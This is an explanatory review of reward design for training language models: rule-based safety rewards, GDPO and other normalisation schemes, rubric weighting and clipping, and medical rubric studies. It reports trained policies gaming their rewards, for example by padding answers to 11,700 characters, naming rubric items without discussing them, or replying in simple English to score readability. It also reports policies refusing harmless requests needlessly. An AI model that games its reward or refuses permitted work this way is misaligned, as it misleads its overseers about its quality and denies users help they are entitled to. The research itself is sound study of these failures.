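The medium grader gets a quarter of the propositions wrong, but the fitted reward still makes few ranking errors on refusals. Fitting probably helps, because it can give less weight to features that don't separate good responses from bad ones.

Small graders do worst on requests that the model should answer, and policies trained with smaller graders made more needless refusals. Safety stayed about the same across grader sizes. Refusal style was good with the smallest grader, worse with the middle sizes and good again with the largest. Mu and colleagues suggest that the smallest grader mostly encouraged refusing, so the policy learned to refuse well.

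### How the trained models behaved

The main experiment compared three large models, all trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The first used only helpfulness data, the second added human safety data, and the third added rule-based rewards instead. Members of the research team then judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. The test included 283 prompts that the model should answer and 70 that it should refuse outright.

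| Training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The model with rule-based rewards scores clearly higher than the one with human safety data, but only 1.3 points higher than the helpfulness-only model, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8.

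The safety gain over the helpfulness-only model is clearer in a larger automated test, which used 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of user conversations. Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, rated 85.7% of the helpfulness-only model's responses as safe, compared with 95.2% for the model trained with rule-based rewards and 98.8% for the model trained with human safety data.

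The model trained on human data was therefore the safest, but it ranks last on F1 because F1 weights unsafe responses and needless refusals equally. In the human evaluation, it beats the model trained with rule-based rewards if one percentage point of unsafe responses counts for more than about 4.5 points of needless refusals.

### Hand-set weights

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights themselves. They gave the ideal class a weight of 1, acceptable responses with flawed style 1/3, unacceptable and illogical responses −1/3, and disallowed content −1. They trained one medium-sized policy with these weights and another with all of them multiplied by ten. (The appendix appears to swap the column headings for safety and over-refusal in these runs, so the figures below follow the description in the text.)

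| Weights | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | Ideal refusal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1 |
| Hand-set | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 93.1 |
| Hand-set × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9 |

The fitted weights gave the fewest needless refusals, but both hand-set versions were safer. The F1 scores differ by little more than their standard errors of 0.8 to 0.9. The scale of the weights affected refusal style. The weaker hand-set weights almost never produced an ideal refusal, and multiplying them by ten largely fixed this. The hand-set versions also used only the five classes, not the individual propositions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fitting.

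Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, automated rule writing but did not fit the weights. They had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, explain why one response in a pair was better, extract rules from its reasoning and merge the duplicates. A smaller model scored each response 1 on every rule it satisfied and 0 on the others. The reward was the preference score plus the unweighted mean of these rule scores, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

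The researchers multiplied the mean by 10 and subtracted 7.5 to bring it to the same scale as the preference score. Under GRPO the subtraction cancels out, so the factor of 10 sets the balance between rules and preference. With 25 rules, each would be worth 0.4 points.

The resulting model won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, after a correction for length, compared with 16.8% for the best baseline. However, the judge could count a rule as satisfied only if the response was also concise. In two runs that removed the rescaling, the conciseness requirement or both, the win rate fell to 14.5% and 16.5%, no better than the best baseline. The extracted rules may be useful, but the gain depended on the hand-set scale and the conciseness requirement.

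A longer training run gave some evidence that the rules also limit reward hacking. Over two passes through the data, the ordinary GRPO model began to do worse against its starting point, while the model with rules held steady. But a baseline tuned to control length also held steady, and each check used only 128 prompts.

### Leaving out the preference score

Mu and colleagues tested whether the rules alone could provide the reward on safety prompts by dropping the preference score on those prompts and keeping it on all others. On requests that the model should answer, the share of responses without a needless refusal fell from 93.7% to 91.3%, and safety barely changed. This suggests that the rules supplied most of the useful signal on safety prompts, although the test didn't measure how good the answers were.

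Removing helpfulness from the reward on every prompt can do much more harm. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability of a fixed answer. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus the probability that the response was harmful. On other prompts, it was one minus the probability that the response was a refusal, so a poor answer could get as high a reward as a good one.

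For Llama-3.1-8B, this reward cut the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 28.7% to 4.0% in one run and 15.3% in another. But its answers to ordinary instructions won only 22.7% and 34.1% of comparisons with the original model's answers, where 50% would mean equal quality. Lee and colleagues then added a helpfulness score on the non-harmful prompts. The win rate rose to 59.4% and 53.2%, and attack success fell to 1.7% and 3.3%. The helpfulness score also raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from under 20% to about 45%, but the model remained worse than the original. The score did not reliably prevent needless refusals. One Qwen run refused 70% of the borderline but harmless requests in a test, compared with 18% for the original model.

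Lee and colleagues added the helpfulness score only for harmless prompts. A useful answer to a harmful request therefore can't earn helpfulness points that offset its harm, as it can when the reward includes a preference score for every prompt.

### Responses outside the fitting set

A fitted ranking holds only for responses like those used in the fit. In the worked example, the rule against disallowed content can subtract at most 2 points, because a probability can't exceed 1. The preference score has no such limit, so any disallowed answer with a preference score above 4.4 would outrank the polite refusal, whose total is 2.4. No response in the fitting set scored that high, so the loss was zero, but training the policy for high reward may lead it to write such an answer.

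The grader can also fail. If the policy words its disallowed answer so that the grader gives it a probability of 0.2 instead of 1, the answer's total rises from 0.4 to 2.0, above the judgmental refusal's total. Mu and colleagues checked the reward on held-out examples before training, but those examples came from the same generator as the fitting set. Developers could refit the weights on newer responses, and some later methods adjust the weights during training.

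Lee and colleagues found a failure that depended on how the judge's output was used in training. They used the same judge's probability as the reward in some runs, and in others gave a reward of 1 if the judge put the probability of harm below one half and 0 otherwise. They then counted the responses that a separate classifier identified as harmful but the judge had passed with at least 93% confidence. With the probability as the reward, the share of these errors among responses to harmful prompts fell in both Llama runs, from 1.5% to 0.5% and from 1.7% to 1.3%. With the 1-or-0 reward, it rose from 2.4% to 3.9% and from 2.0% to 3.7%. Testing the judge on a fixed set of responses couldn't have revealed this difference, since both rewards came from the same judge.

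The true levels of missed harm are probably lower. In an audit of other runs, people reviewed responses that the judge had passed but the classifier had flagged, and judged only 13.3% of them harmful.

### Use in OpenAI's models

OpenAI said it had used rule-based rewards in safety training since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use them in later models. The published experiments used a simplified policy that doesn't match any real one, so their results don't measure the safety of a released product.

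OpenAI later described other methods. For o1 and o3 it used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the written policy before it answers. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents the training of GPT-5 as a further step after the rule-based rewards of GPT-4. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the new reward as

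R = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. Some compensation remains for milder cases: a fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 earns the same as a fully safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.5. In a controlled comparison with refusal-based training, the new approach improved safety on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. That comparison changed more than the formula, so it doesn't show whether multiplying the scores works better than a fitted sum.

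## Normalisation: why equal weights do not give equal influence

A weight, whether set by hand or fitted to a ranking, only fixes how much each point on a score adds to the total reward. GRPO learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, so a score's influence also depends on how much it varies among them. Suppose preference scores in a group run from 0.2 to 0.9, while scores on one rule run from 0.90 to 0.94. If both weights are 1, preference can change the total by up to 0.7 and the rule by only 0.04, so preference almost entirely determines which responses the policy learns to favour.

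*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between each reward and the GRPO advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. In the paper's simulation, two equally weighted rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²) = 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

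They also trained three small models to translate English into easy Japanese, adding a score for accuracy to a score for readability. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model replied in simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini preferred this model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers normalised each reward separately before adding them, it preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time. The other two models improved under ordinary GRPO, but separate normalisation helped them more.

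### Adding first or normalising first

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) describes another problem with adding scores before normalising them. Suppose two responses are each scored 1 or 0 on two rules, and the first response breaks both. If the second follows one rule, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it follows both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 either way, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that normalising any two unequal numbers preserves only which one is larger.

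GDPO reverses the order. It normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results:

Aᵢ = w₁(R₁ᵢ − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + w_K(R_Kᵢ − μ_K)/σ_K,

where R₁ᵢ is the first reward for response i, and μ₁ and σ₁ are that reward's mean and standard deviation in the group. A reward that is the same for every response contributes nothing.

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
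|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| 1 and 2 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |

(Liu and colleagues give 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2 because they use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger.)

GDPO then normalises again, this time over all the responses in the training batch. Each group's advantages already average zero, so this step mainly divides every advantage by the same number. It stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and it preserves the difference between following one rule and following two. Without this step, some of the NVIDIA runs failed to converge.

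Normalising each reward before adding them also helps when two rewards move in opposite directions. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that the total barely varies in this case, so GRPO divides by a tiny standard deviation and magnifies noise. For example, if two responses score (0, 1) and (1, 0.01), their totals are 1 and 1.01. GRPO turns this gap of 0.01 into advantages of −1 and +1, while GDPO gives both responses an advantage of zero.

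### What GDPO still cannot distinguish

Within a group, GDPO's advantage is still a weighted sum, with each weight divided by that score's standard deviation. A high score on one rule can therefore still make up for a low score on another, at a rate that changes from prompt to prompt.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that normalising each rule's scores before adding them can separate responses with equal totals, which GRPO treats alike. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which two pass only the first of two rules and the third passes only the second. They say GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages, but with equal weights the advantages are zero, because each response's second score is one minus its first and the normalised scores cancel.

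With three rewards, GDPO can separate such responses. Suppose that, of eight answers, one is correct, four others have the right format, and the remaining three are short enough, so each passes exactly one test. GRPO gives all eight an advantage of zero. Before the batch step, GDPO gives the correct answer +0.87, the well-formatted ones −0.15 and the short ones −0.09. But the correct answer gets the highest advantage only because fewer answers in this group pass the correctness test than the other two. If four answers were correct and one had the right format, the well-formatted answer would get +0.87 and each correct one −0.15.

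### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues first trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. They averaged five runs of each method. On a standard test of tool calling, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 30.2% accuracy with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and its rate of correct format rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less, with accuracy rising from 39.2% to 40.9% and correct format from 81.6% to 82.2%. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so part of the gain may come from putting the rewards on a common scale.

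A simpler change is to subtract the group mean but not divide by the standard deviation. The totals 0 and 2 then give larger advantages than 0 and 1. But when Liu and colleagues tried this on the smaller model, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never produced the correct format. One possible reason is that when responses tie on correctness, ordinary GRPO scales up a difference in format, which stays small without the division.

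In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other was for staying within 4,000 tokens. The next table shows the results on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems.

| Model | Accuracy before training | With GRPO | With GDPO | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
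| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods reduced accuracy on these problems, but GDPO reduced it less. Before training, between 71% and 92% of the answers were too long. Across five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten of 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. It produced fewer overlong answers in all 15. Normalising first didn't stop the models from maximising the easier length reward early in training.

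On programming problems with two rewards, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points over GRPO. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly the same, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and fewer of its answers were too long.

Other researchers have found that the order of normalising and adding matters. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model held its peak accuracy when its rewards were normalised first, but peaked early and then declined when they were added first. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) combined a yes-or-no checklist with a preference score to train an image generator. Training on either reward alone lowered the other, while training on both with GDPO raised both.

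### Rare violations and small differences

Dividing by the standard deviation increases the weight of rare violations. Suppose a rule is scored 1 if followed and 0 if broken. If one of eight responses breaks it, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so that response gets (0 − 0.875)/0.331 = −2.65 on the rule. If four of the eight break it, each of those four gets −1.

| Responses breaking the rule | Advantage for breaking it | Advantage for following it | Gap |
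|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | −2.65 | +0.38 | 3.02 |
| 2 of 8 | −1.73 | +0.58 | 2.31 |
| 4 of 8 | −1.00 | +1.00 | 2.00 |
| 6 of 8 | −0.58 | +1.73 | 2.31 |
| 7 of 8 | −0.38 | +2.65 | 3.02 |

If only one of 64 responses broke a rule, its normalised score would be −7.9. Such a large penalty can help with a serious rule, since the policy has few violations to learn from. But the penalty's size depends only on how often responses break the rule, so a threat and an equally rare needless repetition get the same penalty. Sparrow's running normalisation also magnified rare violations, but over many conversations.

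The same arithmetic magnifies noise. If all eight responses follow a rule and the judge gives seven of them 0.98 and one 0.97, the response with 0.97 also gets −2.65. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero when every score is identical, but this helps little here. The constant Fan and colleagues use, 0.0001, changes −2.65 to −2.57. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the noise in a normalised update. This limit quadruples when the standard deviation halves and everything else stays the same.

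Ordinary GRPO has this problem too when the main reward is the same for every response in a group. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that a small extra reward can then determine the whole advantage. The extra reward's weight appears in both the numerator and the standard deviation and cancels, so making it ten times smaller doesn't change the advantage.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) recommends not dividing by the standard deviation when scores are finely graded. With division, a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 gets the same advantages (−1.22, 0 and +1.22) as a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, although the first group's rewards are spread ten times as widely. In the paper's experiment, subtracting only the mean produced faster improvement and a higher peak reward. This conflicts with the tool-calling result, where the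 model never learned the format without this division, so neither approach is safe for every set of rewards.

Separate normalisation can also weaken the most important reward. Suppose five rewards are uncorrelated, and correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 while the four secondary rewards each have a standard deviation of 0.1. By Ichihara and colleagues' formula, correctness has a correlation of 0.93 with the advantage when GRPO adds the raw rewards. After separate normalisation, that correlation falls to 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, the same as for each secondary reward. *What Broke & Why* attributes failed GDPO runs with five rewards to such dilution, and recommends giving secondary rewards only for correct answers. The evidence is weak because it comes from four variants in one project's logs, and some of those runs crashed.

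### Why equalising the judge's gains can backfire

A score's standard deviation depends on how many responses satisfy the criterion and how sharply the judge separates them from the rest. Fan and colleagues study this separation using a criterion's gain, which is the gap between its mean scores when met and when unmet. With Mistral-7B as the judge, gains averaged about 22 points on their log-ratio scale, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria, so equally weighted criteria had very different influence.

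Rescaling each criterion so that its scores average 0 when it is unmet and 1 when it is met can make the combined reward rank responses less accurately. Fan and colleagues tried this on PointRubric, a dataset with true labels for whether each response meets each criterion. The share of prompts for which the reward ranked every response correctly by the number of criteria satisfied fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. The rescaling used the true labels, which developers wouldn't have in ordinary training.

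To explain this, they split the difference in reward between responses i and j into three parts:

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E.

Here K is the number of criteria, Δₖ is the gain of criterion k, and Δ̄ is the average gain. Yᵢₖ is 1 if response i satisfies criterion k and 0 otherwise, and Sᵢ is the number of criteria response i satisfies.

- B = Δ̄(Sᵢ − Sⱼ)/K is the difference that would remain if all gains were equal.
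- G = Σₖ(Δₖ − Δ̄)(Yᵢₖ − Yⱼₖ)/K is the effect of unequal gains.
- E = Σₖ(εᵢₖ − εⱼₖ)/K is the judge's noise, where εᵢₖ is the distance between a score and the typical score for a response that meets, or fails, that criterion.

If three criteria have gains of 12, 3 and 3, the average gain is 6. Response P satisfies the second and third criteria, and response Q satisfies only the first. P should rank higher because it satisfies more criteria, and B is 6 × 1/3 = 2 in its favour. But G is (−3 − 3 − 6)/3 = −4, so without noise P scores 2 points lower than Q. Equalising the gains would correct this error.

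Equalising can also create an error. Suppose P satisfies only the first criterion and Q satisfies none. On the second criterion, which both fail, the judge happens to score P 4 points lower. With the raw scores, P still leads by (12 − 4)/3 = 2.67. After dividing by the gains, P's advantage on the first criterion is 1 and its disadvantage on the second is 4/3, so P trails by 0.11. Dividing by the second criterion's smaller gain enlarged the noise relative to the real difference on the first.

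Unequal gains can also help when the better response satisfies the criteria that the judge separates most sharply. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the raw scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when G favoured the better response and 86.4% when G favoured the worse one.

### Clipping extreme scores

Fan and colleagues' remedy, Dual-Center Clipping, leaves the gains unequal but limits how much any one criterion can contribute. It sorts all the scores for a prompt, pooled across responses and criteria, and splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that leaves scores closest to the median of their own cluster. It then moves any score outside the range between the two medians to the nearer median, and averages the clipped scores to get the reward. The procedure needs no labels.

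In the earlier case, P satisfied two criteria and Q satisfied one. If the judge scores P at −6, 1.5 and 1.5, and Q at 6, −1.5 and −1.5, their averages are −1 and 1, which wrongly ranks Q above P. The medians of the low and high clusters are −1.5 and 1.5. Clipping the scores to this range changes P's −6 to −1.5 and Q's 6 to 1.5. The averages become 0.5 for P and −0.5 for Q, so P ranks first.

The table shows the share of prompts with every response ranked correctly. RubricHub-6 uses longer rubrics, and a model produced its reference labels.

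| Judge | Dataset | Raw scores | Equalised gains | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 75.3% | 70.3% | 77.2% |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 14.9% | 12.4% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 84.9% | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 37.0% | 22.0% | 42.1% |

Most of the gains from clipping are small, and a better judge helps far more. On PointRubric's separate test set, clipped scores did slightly worse than raw scores with Qwen3.6-27B (81.0% against 81.6%). The lower limit seems to matter little. Across the four settings, clipping at both ends ranked 1,007 of 1,964 groups correctly, and clipping only high scores ranked 1,004 correctly.

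The effect on training was larger. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, using three random seeds per method. On WritingBench, where a separate model grades the writing out of 100, Mistral-7B scored 43.3 before training. After training, it scored 45.8 with raw scores, 48.5 with the judge's probabilities and 52.2 with clipping.

PointRubric assigns a weight of 3 to hard requirements and 1 to softer ones. A test of different weights used these same values to define the correct ranking, yet using them in the reward lowered the share of fully correct rankings in four of ten settings. Weights fitted with the hinge loss from OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards raised that share in nine of ten.

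### Learning what each verdict reveals

Other methods do the reverse of GDPO and give more influence to criteria whose scores vary more, so a criterion that nearly every response satisfies counts for less. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these methods. POW3R adjusts human-assigned weights according to how much responses differ on each criterion, and DIVA weights each criterion by its variance.

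Their own method, Rubric Response Theory, replaces the weighted sum with a model from educational testing. It assumes that each response has an overall quality z, and that the probability of satisfying criterion j is

Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination aⱼ sets how sharply that chance rises with quality, so a verdict on a criterion with high discrimination reveals more. A small network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the criterion's text, and the researchers update it during training with verdicts on the policy's latest responses. The reward is the value of z that best explains all of a response's verdicts, given a normal prior centred on zero.

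Responses that pass the same number of criteria can therefore get different rewards. For example, if two criteria have difficulties 0 and 2, both have discrimination 1, and the prior variance is 1, a response that passes only the easier criterion gets about 0.43, and one that passes only the harder criterion gets about 0.62. A criterion that every response passes can also affect the gaps between rewards, whereas in GDPO it adds nothing.

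The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of medical, scientific and general prompts. Its responses satisfied 75.1% of the criteria on average, compared with 73.4% when it was trained using GRPO with a weighted sum and 74.3% using POW3R. It also scored 1.7 points higher than the weighted-sum model on the weighted total, which was the reward that model was trained on. In medicine and science, scores on all but the easiest criteria improved by between 2.8 and 5.6 points. But the average hardly changed for two other models, falling by 0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and rising by 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each result comes from one training run.

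To test how judge errors affect their method, Yazdani and colleagues deliberately corrupted verdicts and compared the resulting advantages with those from clean verdicts. Their method preserved the advantages better than the plain score when the errors fell on particular criteria. The plain score did better when errors affected all criteria equally or when the judge was too lenient towards long responses.

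The model treats every criterion as a measure of the same underlying quality. That may be reasonable for a rubric about one medical answer, but less so for separate rules on helpfulness and harm, where satisfying one can make the other harder to satisfy. Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several quality scores for rubrics with such trade-offs, but developers would then still have several numbers to combine.

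## Rubric checklists in medical advice: easy criteria offset a missed critical one

A rubric for a medical question may list one decision that the patient's safety depends on, such as whether to call an ambulance, alongside twenty or thirty details that a good answer might mention. If the reward is a weighted sum, a response can get the decision wrong and make up the lost points on the details. Normalising the scores changes how many details are needed to offset the mistake, but doesn't stop them from offsetting it. Researchers have measured how this affects a model trained on such rubrics.

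### A sum or one overall mark

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. The model labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake to avoid). They told the model that a response missing an essential criterion is invalid. A weighted sum can't express this rule, as one of their rubrics shows.

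The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The dose from the standard formula is 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous.

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 |
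| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's own values | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The weights total 5.3. A response that recommends the wrong dose, 500 mEq, but meets every other criterion earns 4.3/5.3 = 0.81. One that recommends the right dose but leaves out the written calculation and the patient's values earns 3.9/5.3 = 0.74, so training on this reward would favour the wrong dose.

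Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. They compared it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one mark from 1 to 10. A judge can then treat a wrong dose as decisive, though nothing forces it to. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, and the researchers describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but sometimes brittle. Their largest reported gain, 31% on HealthBench, is over a judge that had no rubric, so it doesn't measure the difference between the two formulas. (HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians.)

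### Coverage rises while appropriateness falls

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, used two HealthBench scores to test the weighted sum. Rubric coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. They cover, for example, whether the response states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a different model from the training judge, gave both scores.

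The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical prompts, most with 20 to 30 criteria. Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and checked them every 50 steps, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50, and it ended at 23.8.

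The trained model's answers averaged 11,700 characters, almost four times as long as before. Its reply to the message "My baby has a fever" was 10,890 characters long and failed both physician criteria for the case. The first required a clear and suitably urgent recommendation to seek care. The second required the response to ask for the missing details or give advice for each likely situation.

Judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model. With ties and inconsistent verdicts excluded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

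### Ruling out other causes

To find the cause, the researchers changed one part of the training at a time.

| Training on the medical prompts | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 |
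| Same criteria in groups that must hold jointly | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain why it fell. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either, even when combined with ignoring formatting and duplicate criteria and penalising needless tests.

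A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy drifts from its starting model. With the two weaker penalties, appropriateness stayed between 25 and 28. The strongest penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but the policy learned little, and its coverage gain shrank from 5.5 points to 1.8.

The score falls whichever judge is used, but the size of the fall varies. It was 8.2 points with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, and 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

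Supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, raised appropriateness to 66.3. The examples came with the same rubric dataset, and each had the highest rubric score of six answers. Rubric scores can therefore help select good answers even when using them as a training reward does harm. The comparison isn't exact, because the supervised model learned from answers it hadn't written.

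The two runs that changed only the formula recovered 8.9 and 10.7 of the 28.1 lost points, with every criterion's wording unchanged.

Another experiment suggests that missing criteria matter about as much. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, which required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2. Some improvement was likely, because the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test and carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. The result still supports Mahmoud and colleagues, who blamed incomplete rubrics for a similar decline.

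### What the reward pays for before training

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, making one kind of edit at a time, and scored the answers again. The table gives the change in reward on a 100-point scale. ProRubric is the researchers' method, which groups the criteria and rewrites them.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
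|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing an answer changes its score by about one point but doesn't change its quality, so differences of that size are probably noise. Under the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice lowers the score by no more than that, while naming one extra item raises it by 7.3 points. An answer that does both therefore gets a higher score. Grouping removes the gain from naming an item, but deleting the key advice still barely lowers the score. Under ProRubric, deleting that advice lowers the score by 2.2 points, the same amount that naming an item raises it.

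### The payment for improving one criterion

Let pᵢ be the probability that a response satisfies criterion i, wᵢ the criterion's weight, and W the total weight. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is

E[R] = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ)/W.

A small increase in pᵢ therefore raises the expected reward by wᵢ/W times that increase, regardless of how hard the criterion is or whether the response satisfies any others. With four equally weighted criteria, this multiplier is 0.25 for each. Getting the urgency right adds the same reward as reminding the patient to drink water, but the reminder is much easier to learn.

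Now suppose that the four criteria form a group that earns the reward only if all of them hold. If they hold independently, the expected reward is

E[R] = p₁p₂p₃p₄,

and improving the first criterion pays at a rate of p₂p₃p₄.

| Probability that each other criterion holds | Rate under a sum | Rate in a joint group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5³ = 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |

The group gives half as much reward as the sum in the first case and almost three times as much in the second. The two reward rates are equal when each of the other criteria is met with probability 0.63.

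Grouping helps most when a response satisfies every criterion except the critical one. Suppose three easy criteria each hold with probability 0.9 and the critical one with probability 0.1. With grouping, expected reward rises at a rate of 0.729 as the critical criterion's probability increases, but at a rate of only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 for an easy one. With the sum, the rate is 0.25 for either. When a rubric has several groups, each of these rates is multiplied by the group's share of the total weight.

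However, if the policy rarely satisfies any of the criteria, a joint group gives it little to learn from. With the other three at 0.1, the rate is 0.001. Merging each rubric into a single all-or-nothing description produced eight identical rewards for about two thirds of the prompts, and GRPO learns nothing from identical rewards. Appropriateness was still 36.9, but coverage was 33.5, compared with 35.0 for ProRubric.

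### Failure clauses

Grouping criteria can't penalize an error that no criterion covers. For example, a response loses no points for recommending a needless test if no criterion forbids it. ProRubric therefore adds a failure clause to each group, which names something that makes the response fail that group whatever else it contains.

Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, called dimensions, and rewrites each group as a short description ending in its failure clause. The judge then gives one yes-or-no verdict per dimension. A dimension's weight is the sum of the weights of its criteria.

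One prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | Presenting the situation as non-urgent |
| Possible causes | 118 | Mentioning only harmless causes |
| Expected tests | 36 | Leaving out CT scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | Using unexplained jargon |

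Extra detail cannot offset a failure within the same dimension, but the reward is still a sum across dimensions. A response that treats the accident as non-urgent but passes the other three dimensions earns 174/233 = 0.75. One that recognises the emergency but fails on possible causes earns 115/233 = 0.49, because the criteria about causes carried more of the original weight. A mask on essential criteria would also remove the first response's 174 points.

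With ProRubric, Qwen3-4B scored 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage, both higher than with the weighted sum. Its answer about the baby's fever was half as long and met both physician criteria. Qwen3-8B scored 45.8 on appropriateness with ProRubric and 29.5 with the weighted sum.

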